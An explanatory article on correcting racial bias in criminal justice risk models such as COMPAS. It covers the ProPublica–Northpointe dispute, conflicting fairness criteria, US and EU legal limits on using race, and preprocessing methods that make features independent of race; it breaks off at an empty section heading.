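# Removing racial bias from criminal justice risk models before or during training, and what each approach leaves explainable

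## Risk scores, racial disparities and where a correction can be made

A recidivism risk model is a statistical rule that estimates a person's chance of a new arrest within a fixed period, often two years. Courts, parole boards and probation services across the United States use such models. Judges consult the scores when deciding bail and sometimes at sentencing, and parole boards do so when considering requests for release, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026). Black defendants tend to receive higher scores than white defendants, and the gap can persist even when the developer leaves race out of the model. Statisticians have proposed two main ways to remove this gap while building the model. One rewrites the inputs so that they carry no information about race, and the other keeps the inputs as recorded but changes how the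 model learns from them.

### From a jail booking to a score

A developer builds a risk model from the records of people whose later history is already known. Each record holds features, the model's input variables, such as age or number of prior arrests, and an outcome, usually whether the person was arrested again. A training procedure searches for the rule that best reproduces the outcomes from the features. The rule then uses a new defendant's features to calculate a probability of the outcome, which vendors often convert into a coarser scale.

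The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the company Northpointe. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its use in Broward County, Florida. Most people booked into the county jail fill in a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into at least three scores, for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failure to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county uses the scores mainly to decide whether to hold or release someone before trial. ProPublica reported that they are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and that Northpointe does not disclose the calculation.

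A judge can depart from the score, and Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* that decision makers typically have wide latitude in how they interpret and act on such scores. Interpreting them can also be difficult because the same rating can correspond to different rearrest rates for different groups. In Broward County, 61% of men rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a woman rated high risk was slightly more likely than not to avoid a new arrest in that period.

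Much of the research on correcting these models uses the Broward records. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. The published file contains each person's age, sex, race as recorded by the sheriff's office, adult and juvenile criminal history, COMPAS scores, and any new arrest within two years. The file has flaws as test data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely changed the error rates at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS.

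### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its main evidence was the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had received a medium or high score. This rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among people who did have a new arrest, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had received a low score.

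Northpointe answered that this was the wrong comparison. Its analysts instead compared predictive value, the share of people labeled higher risk who were arrested again, and found it about equal for the two groups. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, so on this view a score is fair if it implies the same likelihood of a new arrest regardless of race.

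Both sides had their arithmetic right. These are ProPublica's counts, with medium and high scores merged into "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Three fairness criteria recur throughout the literature, and the table is enough to check all of them.

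*Statistical parity* requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions, or the same share of people labelled high risk. COMPAS falls far short of this here, giving the higher-risk label to 2,174 of 3,696 Black defendants (59%) and 854 of 2,454 white defendants (35%).

*Equalized odds* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. COMPAS fails this test too, because its false positive rate is 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488), as ProPublica reported.

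*Calibration* means that people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in every group. Among defendants COMPAS labeled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. Among those labeled low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants did. These rates are close but not equal, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, judged COMPAS approximately well calibrated across the full ten-point scale.

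Chouldechova also showed why Northpointe could not simply have fixed the error rates and kept the predictive value. Write *p* for the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then, in any group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from the definitions of its terms. Of the people with a new arrest, the tool correctly flags a share equal to 1 − FNR. PPV determines the number of false alarms per correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the number of people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate and introduces the factor *p* / (1 − *p*). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

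In the Broward data, *p*, the share of defendants arrested again, is 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. If COMPAS had a predictive value of 59% and missed 48% of future arrests in both groups, its false positive rate would still be about 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that closing this gap while holding predictive value at 59% would require the tool to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest.

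Conversely, equalizing error rates can make predictive value unequal. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole, in which half the women and two thirds of the men fail. Both groups have identical error rates of 40%, yet 40% of the women predicted to fail do not, compared with 25% of the men predicted to fail. This difference arises only because the two groups fail at different rates.

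*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general version for probability scores. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people with the outcome, and the same among people without it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome, and they can come close to holding only if one of those is close to true. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgment. Calibration also rules out statistical parity when the groups' rearrest rates differ, because each group's calibrated scores average to its own rearrest rate, so the score distributions must differ too.

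So a developer has to choose a criterion before correcting anything.

### Why leaving race out does not remove it

Dropping race from a model's inputs, the obvious remedy, leaves in proxies, which are features that carry information about race because they are correlated with it. Race here is the protected attribute, the characteristic on which the scores should not depend. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, tested six features in the Broward data for association with race: sex, age, the number of prior adult offences, and three counts of juvenile charges (felonies, misdemeanours and others). The tests rejected independence from race for all six. The weakest result, for other juvenile charges, had a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, and the p-value for prior offences was smaller by some fifty orders of magnitude. With thousands of records, even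 a weak association can produce a small p-value, so these results establish that the associations exist but are a poorer guide to their strength.

Johndrow and Lum trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on six features that did not include race. When anyone with a predicted probability above one half was counted as high risk, the model's false positive rate was 24% for Black defendants, 13% for white defendants and 12% for Hispanic defendants. Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, found a disparity both in Northpointe's COMPAS scores and in an ordinary neural network they trained on the Broward records. The gap between Black and white defendants in the share predicted to be high risk was 21 percentage points for the neural network and 18 points for COMPAS on the same people.

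A risk model's prediction depends only on its features, so if the features vary with race, the prediction generally will too. Some of that variation may reflect how the authorities treated people before the model scored them. Berk and colleagues note that a prior record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment by police, courts and other institutions.

Deleting the proxies along with race would not work in the Broward data, because all six features are proxies and the model would have nothing left to predict from. Any workable correction has to keep the features in some form and deal with the information about race they contain.

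### Rearrest is not reoffending

Everything so far uses recorded new arrests to stand in for new crimes, which are what courts care about. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates in 2015 at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. Some people in the "no new arrest" rows of the table will have committed an offence without being arrested for it.

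The difference between rearrest and reoffending matters more for racial fairness because the chance of getting caught is not the same for everyone. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend, and police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half in the second. The recorded rearrest rates will be 30% and 20%. A model perfectly calibrated to those records will rate the first group as riskier, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

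For drug offences there is good evidence of a skew of this kind. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey-based estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. They argue that the skew extends to violent crime, where the evidence is more mixed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within states, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent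 crimes against Black victims, and that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less. The data leave out unreported crimes, so they do not settle the matter, but they are evidence against using a single correction factor for all arrests.

Courts act on what they believe about a defendant, and their decisions also affect the outcome. Mishler and colleagues therefore argue that a risk tool should estimate what would happen *without* an intervention. Historical records do not include that outcome for people who received one.

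The fairness criteria equalized odds and calibration both compare predictions with recorded arrests, so errors in those records affect both. Johndrow and Lum prefer statistical parity because it does not use the outcome. They argue that nobody can measure how far the arrest data are skewed, and that until someone can, the reasonable default is to treat all races as equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova does not pursue statistical parity because it is hard to justify in this setting, and Kleinberg and colleagues think it is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment.

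The disagreement over parity is mostly about how much of the gap in rearrest rates reflects a real difference in reoffending. If the gap is an artefact of policing, parity corrects for it, but if part of the gap is real, parity makes the model understate risk in one group and overstate it in the other. The case for parity looks stronger for a score like the general COMPAS one, which counts any new misdemeanour or felony, including drug arrests, than for a score restricted to violence.

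### Three places to intervene

Mishler and colleagues group the available corrections by whether they change the training data, the training process, or the finished model's output.

Output adjustment is the easiest correction to install because it needs only the existing score and the person's race. An agency can therefore apply it to a proprietary tool without access to its internals. One version sets a different high-risk cutoff for each racial group. Another flips some labels at random, with probabilities that depend on race and the original label, so that error rates match across groups. Both are awkward to defend to the person affected, since two people with the same score can get different labels because of their race or by chance.

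The other two corrections act earlier. Preprocessing changes the training data before anyone fits a model, here by making the features statistically independent of race. Johndrow and Lum's method does this, for example by replacing a count of prior arrests with a race-adjusted count. In-training debiasing leaves the features as recorded and changes the training objective or constraints to reduce the disparity, which makes the model fit the arrest data less closely. Wadsworth and colleagues used this approach.

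Preprocessing and in-training debiasing can aim at the same fairness criterion but differ in what a developer, an auditor or a defence lawyer can truthfully explain about a score. Suppose a defendant has five prior arrests. After preprocessing, the model may receive the number three, which appears nowhere in the defendant's file. After in-training debiasing, it receives five, which a lawyer can check, but the weight on that number reflects a fairness requirement as well as the link between prior arrests and new ones.

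## What must be explained, to whom, and when race may be used

Some corrections change the data, so a model may receive three prior arrests when the file shows five. Whether this matters depends on who wants an explanation and what they will do with it. It also depends on the law, which gives some people a right to an explanation and restricts when an agency may use a person's race. A developer should settle these requirements before choosing a method, because some corrections that work statistically need information that an agency may not lawfully use, and others produce scores that nobody can defend in a hearing.

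### Who needs what

People who ask for an explanation of a risk score may want any of four things: the full rule for calculating scores, the reasons for one score, a way to check the facts behind it, or what would have changed it. Six groups give or receive these explanations, and their needs differ.

| Who | What they do with the tool | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and corrects the model | The whole rule, and how the correction altered it |
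| Agency | Buys the tool, runs it and answers for it | The whole rule, in a form its staff can defend in court |
| Judge | Weighs the score against other evidence | The main reasons for one score, and the tool's known limits |
| Defendant and counsel | Contest the score | The facts behind it, the calculation, and what would have changed it |
| Auditor | Measures accuracy and disparity | The whole rule or free access to run it, plus records that include race |
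| Legislature | Decides whether and on what terms courts may use such tools | The fairness criterion and its cost, in plain words |

An explanation that suits one of these groups can be useless to another. An auditor can learn a great deal about a random forest by running its code on thousands of records, but the same code does little to help a defendant whose hearing is days away.

Counsel has a practical reason to ask what would have changed the score. If the file lists someone else's arrest, counsel needs to know whether removing it would move the client from high risk to medium or change nothing. Judges may care less about this. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yacoby and colleagues in which judges ignored what-if explanations because they saw their job as deciding real cases.

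### Four tests

These needs lead to four tests for any corrected model.

In the *record test*, counsel looks for each value that entered the model in the client's file. A value passes if it appears there or can be calculated by simple arithmetic from something that does, as age can from a date of birth.

Under the recomputation test, a defence expert given the inputs should be able to reach the same score as the agency. The expert needs the exact version of the model, every weight and cutoff, and any random numbers the software used.

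A vendor passes the *reason test* if the reason it states for a score matches what drives the score. If a report attributes a high score mainly to prior arrests, lowering that count and changing nothing else should lower the score by roughly as much as the report implies. A vendor can publish all its code and still fail this test if the summary it attaches to each score misdescribes what the code does.

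*The correction test is whether the agency can explain the model's correction for race.* A good explanation states the fairness criterion and the data behind the correction, whether the person's own race entered the calculation, and what score the person would have received without the correction. Agencies may be uncomfortable disclosing that comparison, because a correction that lowers some people's scores can raise other people's.

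### Loomis and the secret weights

The best-known US decision on explaining a risk score concerns COMPAS. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had also charged him over a drive-by shooting, but he denied any part in it. COMPAS charts in his presentence report rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited the assessment as one of several reasons for ruling out probation. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, kept secret how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not verify that the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

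In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could see the scores and argue against them. The report also listed the answers to 21 questions about his history, such as his 12 previous arrests, and he could check those. In effect, the court accepted a partial pass on the record test as enough. COMPAS failed the recomputation test outright, so Loomis could not learn how much the 12 arrests mattered.

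A dispute about gender in the same case shows why secrecy is a problem. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted gender as a factor linked to crime. The state replied that men and women took the same assessment and that the tool then compared each person with a reference group of their own gender. These are different ways of using a protected attribute, and the court did not establish which description was right. It allowed the use of gender because it thought this made the tool more accurate.

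The court did bar Wisconsin judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions, including that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

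A caution that the weights are secret does not help anyone work them out. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

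*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017. It is also a weaker precedent on race than its fame suggests, because Loomis brought no equal protection claim and the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

Some scholars go further and argue that due process requires an explainable model, according to *Algorithms and Recidivism*, a review of 126 papers by Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues (2024). In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), as Nguyen and colleagues recount, a federal court in New York let an expert inspect data used to train COMPAS, under strict confidentiality terms. That arrangement meets an auditor's needs, but it leaves an ordinary defendant in about the same position as Loomis.

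### Idaho's right to inspect

Idaho took the opposite course for tools used before trial. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) requires everything used to build or validate such a tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a score, or an expert witness has relied on one, the parties may review all the calculations and data behind it. Builders and users cannot claim trade secrecy to withhold the building and validation materials in a criminal or civil case. The advocacy group EPIC, in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), described it as the first state law of its kind. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 and remains in the 2026 Idaho Code under the heading *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019).

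Idaho's law gives the defence the materials for both the record test and the recomputation test, and it lets auditors examine any correction for race. It does not require anyone to explain anything, so an agency could comply by handing over a model with thousands of parameters and leaving counsel to work out the reasons for a score. The law covers only pretrial decisions about bail and release conditions, not scores prepared for sentencing or parole.

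As introduced, the Idaho bill would have barred any tool until formal testing had found it "free of bias", defined as predicting successfully at the same rate for protected and unprotected classes, with balanced error rates. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, so the law gives a strong right to inspect tools but sets no fairness criterion for them. If successful prediction meant predictive value, no imperfect tool could have met the requirement where rearrest rates differ between the classes, as Chouldechova showed.

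In November 2024 the Idaho Supreme Court ordered that, from January 2025, courts could consider only the pretrial risk assessment tools it had approved (*In re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools*, 2024). It approved two, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment, on condition that they are validated locally every five years. A developer would need the court's approval before any Idaho judge could consider scores from a race-corrected model.

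Nguyen and colleagues report that California's pretrial statute calls for information on how the tool scores and weights each item, and for risk levels and predictive accuracy by race or ethnicity. This information serves auditors well and gives legislators figures for judging the policy.

### The EU's high-risk duties and right to explanation

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties for these tools according to their intended use. Article 5 bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending based on more than profiling alone. This use covers assessments made for authorities that prevent or prosecute crime or carry out criminal penalties, which can include prisons and probation services.

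For a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer or vendor) must make the output clear enough for the deployer (here the agency) to interpret and use properly. The provider must also examine its data for bias and take steps to prevent or reduce it. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on a listed system's output. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. EU or national law can restrict this right.

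Of the four tests, the reason test is closest to Article 86. The article gives the person no express right to the weights or to a recalculation, so a defendant in Idaho has a stronger claim to those. But Article 86 makes the agency responsible for explaining, whereas Idaho's law leaves the defence to find the reasons.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

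| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Article 5 ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality |
| 27 July 2026 | A wider legal basis for using sensitive data to correct bias (Article 4a) |
| 2 August 2026 | The right to explanation (Article 86), on the Act's general start date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in service |

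The start date for Article 86 is somewhat uncertain. The amendment postponed the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set duties for them, but not Article 86. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not start until December 2027.

The Act's transitional rules also exempt operators of high-risk systems already in service from everything except the Article 5 bans until the design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. A prisoner who asks for an explanation today can cite Article 86, but the prison service would have good grounds to refuse.

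The exemption may also discourage agencies from correcting old tools. If retraining a tool to reduce racial disparity counts as a significant design change, an agency that does so loses the exemption and must meet the full duties sooner.

### Race in training and race in scoring

A risk model can use race at two points. During *training*, developers measure or remove a disparity using the recorded race of people whose outcomes are already known. During *scoring*, the agency enters the race of the person before the court. Some corrections need race only in training, while others need it at both points.

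| Approach | Race in training | Race in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving race out, no correction | No | No |
| Preprocessing that adjusts each feature by race | Yes | Yes |
| In-training debiasing | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A separate high-risk cutoff for each racial group | Yes | Yes |

Johndrow and Lum's form of preprocessing requires knowing a person's race to score them, because the adjustment depends on it. For example, five prior arrests might become three for a member of one group and six for a member of another.

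In-training debiasing can avoid this. The developer can add a fairness penalty, a term in the training objective that grows with the disparity between groups. Another option is to train an adversary, a second model that predicts race from the first model's output, and to adjust the first model to make those predictions less accurate. Both methods use race to set the weights, but the finished model can run on unchanged features alone. If race is not also a feature, two people with identical records get identical scores. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose other models that use race to estimate the weights but not to distinguish between defendants.

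Using race in scoring also creates an evidence problem. If the sheriff's office records a defendant's race wrongly, the software applies the wrong adjustment, and for a defendant of mixed race it may not be clear which adjustment is right. Counsel would have to apply the record test to race as well.

Whatever the method, an auditor needs to know the race of a sample of the people the tool has scored. Even a developer who leaves race out of the model and makes no correction needs this data to measure racial disparity.

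### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Courts review most government distinctions leniently but apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications. According to Nguyen and colleagues, such a classification must be the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling government interest. They cite *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), which applied strict scrutiny to all racial classifications by any level of government. The case involved a federal programme that favoured minority contractors, so a benign purpose does not exempt a racial adjustment from strict scrutiny.

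The Supreme Court tightened the doctrine in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which struck down race-conscious university admissions. Outside admissions, the majority wrote, the Court's precedents had recognised only two interests as compelling enough to justify using race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. A general wish to offset skewed policing probably fits neither. A county that could prove its own officers had made discriminatory arrests would have a better case, at least for adjusting for those arrests.

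Using race in scoring was already hard to defend legally before the 2023 *Harvard* decision. Nguyen and colleagues found a consensus in legal sources against using race as an input to recidivism tools, but disagreement about sex and age. For instance, the court in *Loomis* accepted the use of gender, while New Jersey's pretrial statute forbids recommendations that discriminate by gender. Yang and Dobbie, writing before *Harvard*, say the mainstream view is that using race directly is likely unconstitutional. They dispute this view, arguing that a developer may need to include race in the calculation to remove its influence from the result.

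Equal protection cases also require the state to treat similarly situated people alike. Whether preprocessing meets this requirement depends largely on who counts as similarly situated. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a test in which an auditor looks for pairs of defendants with similar histories but different races, where one is scored high risk and the other low. A method that changes five arrests to three or six depending on race could produce such pairs by design.

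Defenders of the adjustment can answer that the two people are not similarly situated if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. They would need evidence of how large that disparity is, and Johndrow and Lum themselves argue that nobody can measure it. A court applying strict scrutiny is unlikely to accept an adjustment whose proper size is unknown.

In-training debiasing should be easier to defend in court, because the finished rule treats identical records the same way. A challenger could still argue that the developer chose the weights for their racial effect. The closest analogy is *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), in which a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy that opponents said the board had designed to change the school's racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024. None of these cases concerned a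 corrected risk score, so the legal advantage of in-training debiasing is a prediction about how courts will rule.

The Constitution does little to compel a correction. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law is not invalid simply because it affects one race more than another. A defendant who challenges an uncorrected tool that leaves race out must therefore prove discriminatory intent as well as unequal results. A developer who only kept prior arrests in the model will rarely have left evidence of intent.

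### The retreat from disparate-impact rules

Federal civil rights regulations once filled part of that gap. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money, including many police forces, courts and corrections departments. The Justice Department's regulations under Title VI also prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, even without discriminatory intent. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private parties from suing over effects alone, which left enforcement to the government.

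In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to reduce their use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the discriminatory-effect provisions from its Title VI regulations. A county whose tool rates far more Black defendants as high risk, with no sign of intent to discriminate, now faces much less risk of action from the department. The ban on intentional discrimination remains, and it can apply to a tool that adjusts scores by race. Federal pressure has therefore shifted against corrections that use race in scoring.

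State law can still give a reason to correct a tool. Illinois, according to Nguyen and colleagues, requires that its statewide pretrial tool not discriminate on the basis of race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighbourhood. That wording could support a challenge to an uncorrected tool with a large disparity, but it could equally support a challenge to a tool that treats five arrests differently depending on the defendant's race.

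### Sensitive data in the EU

Under European data protection law, organisations may process data on racial or ethnic origin only on narrow grounds, because it is a special category of personal data. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to agencies that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A probation service can therefore rely on this permission when it checks a purchased tool for bias.

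The permission is exceptional and covers only what is strictly necessary. The organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use, apply measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why it needed the sensitive data.

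These conditions are easier to meet when the correction is made during training. A developer can hold race data in a restricted file, fit the model, check the result and delete the file. Preprocessing that needs race at scoring has more difficulty meeting them, because the agency must collect and process every new person's race for as long as the tool is in use. The agency could argue that it corrects bias each time it scores someone, but it would then have to explain why using the person's race is strictly necessary when in-training debiasing can work without knowing that person's race when scoring them.

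## Making the features independent of race before training

Preprocessing requires the race of every person an agency scores, which is its main legal weakness. Its advantage is a mathematical guarantee that once the features are independent of race, no model that uses them alone can give one racial group systematically higher scores than another, however the developer trains it. The guarantee covers only statistical parity, and it holds only to the extent that the adjustment makes the features independent of race.

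### Why independent features give independent predictions

Write *z* for a person's race, *x* for the full set of features and *ŷ* for the prediction. A model that leaves race out calculates *ŷ* from *x* alone, so the distribution of predictions within one racial group is

p(ŷ | z) = ∫ p(ŷ | x) p(x | z) dx

The term p(ŷ | x) describes the model, which treats everyone with the same features alike. Race enters only through p(x | z), which describes how common each combination of features is in that group. If the features are independent of race, p(x | z) equals the overall distribution p(x), and the formula becomes

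p(ŷ | z) = ∫ p(ŷ | x) p(x) dx = p(ŷ)

If the features are independent of race, every group has the same distribution of predictions, which is statistical parity. Johndrow and Lum base their method on this argument. It holds for both a points table and a neural network, and it does not use the outcome being predicted.

The features have to be independent of race when taken together, not just individually. For example, two yes/no features might each be "yes" for half the people in either racial group, but the two answers always match in group A and always differ in group B. A developer who checked each feature separately would find no link to race, even though the two together identify a person's group with certainty.

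### Quantile repair

An early procedure of this kind comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. It replaces each value of a numerical feature with one that depends on the person's rank within their own group:

1. Rank the people in each group on the feature and note everyone's percentile.
2. At each percentile, look up the value in every group and take the median of those values.
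3. Give that median to everyone at that percentile.

In their illustration, which uses invented test scores, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so they are at the same percentile. Both receive an adjusted score of 625, halfway between their original scores.

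After the repair, the feature has the same distribution in every group, and people keep their order within their own group. The procedure uses the median because it changes the groups' values the least in total. It does not change the outcome column.

A developer can also repair the features only partially. In the simpler version, the new value is (1 − λ) times the recorded value plus λ times the fully repaired one, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. Another version, random repair, gives each person either the full repair or none, with λ as the chance of repair. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) tested both with gender as the protected attribute and reports prediction errors of 20.7% for random repair and 21.4% for the simpler version, so the choice made little difference to accuracy.

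The dataset matters much more. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the shares classified correctly in each outcome class, so guessing scores 50%. Full repair by gender lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72% on census income data. Full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50% on German credit data, making the model no better than guessing. None of their test data came from criminal justice.

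Quantile repair treats each feature separately, so it cannot guarantee that the features together are independent of race. It also works poorly on features that take few values. A fixed rule must give the same replacement to everyone in a racial group who has "yes" on a yes/no feature. As Johndrow and Lum point out, the repaired feature then contains as much information about race as the original did. Counts of prior arrests have a milder form of this problem because many people share each low count.

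### Adjusting four prior arrests

Johndrow and Lum replace the median with the pooled distribution, that of all groups combined, and they break ties at random. For a feature without ties, such as a finely measured age, the adjusted value is

w = G⁻¹(F_z(x))

Here F_z(x) is the share of the person's racial group with value *x* or lower, and G⁻¹ gives the value at that percentile in the pooled data. Of all the ways to make one feature independent of race and give it the pooled distribution, this map changes the values least. Using the pooled distribution also keeps the adjusted data realistic for later users. For a random forest, the choice of target distribution barely matters, because decision trees use only the order of the values.

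Counts need the random step. Take two equal-sized groups with these constructed figures for prior arrests:

| Share of people with at most | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 22% | 36% | 48% | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Group B | 54% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Pooled | 38% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

In group A, 48% of people have three or fewer prior arrests and 60% have four or fewer, so people with four arrests fill the range from the 48th to the 60th percentile. For each of them, the software draws a random point in that range and looks it up in the pooled row. A draw between 48 and 50 gives two arrests, and a draw between 50 and 60 gives three. The four arrests therefore become three with probability 10/12, or 5/6, and two with probability 1/6.

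For someone in group B with the same four arrests, the draw is between 72 and 80. A draw up to 75 changes the four arrests to five (probability 3/8), and a higher draw changes them to six (probability 5/8).

An adjusted count of three covers percentiles 50 to 60 in both groups, so 10% of each group receives it. These people all have four recorded arrests in group A, but two or fewer in group B. The adjusted count measures a person's rank within their group, so it is hard to explain from that person's file.

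Yes/no features work the same way. Suppose two thirds of one group have a feature and one third of the other do. Each person in the first group who has it keeps it with probability 3/4, and each person in the second who lacks it gains it with probability 1/4, so about half of each group ends up with it. Sex is one of the six features in the Broward data, so the adjusted files record some men as women and some women as men.

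### One feature at a time or in a chain

A developer can apply this map to each feature separately. Each adjusted feature then has a fairly plain meaning, such as a race-adjusted number of prior arrests, and Johndrow and Lum accept that some users may prefer this because it is easier to interpret. But combinations of the adjusted features can still reveal race, as they can after quantile repair.

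Their full method closes the gap by adjusting the features in sequence. The developer first adjusts age by comparing each person with others of the same race. The developer then adjusts prior arrests by comparing people of the same race and adjusted age, and other juvenile charges by comparing people who also match on adjusted prior arrests. The process continues in the same way through juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and sex. The developer can choose whatever order is convenient.

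The chain works because of a basic rule of probability, which splits the joint distribution of the adjusted features into steps:

p(w₁, w₂, w₃, … | z) = p(w₁ | z) × p(w₂ | w₁, z) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, z) × …

Each adjustment makes the new feature independent of race and of every feature adjusted before it. The factors therefore reduce to p(w₁), p(w₂), p(w₃) and so on, and the product no longer contains *z*.

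In a simulation with 10,000 records and two features, adjusting the features separately narrowed the difference in predictions between the groups but left a visible gap. Using the chain made the two groups' distributions of predictions nearly indistinguishable.

The chain also removes the links between features. A 20-year-old has had less time to be arrested than a 50-year-old, so four prior arrests rank higher among 20-year-olds. Two people of the same race with four arrests each can therefore receive different adjusted counts if their ages differ.

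### How a wrong model leaves race behind

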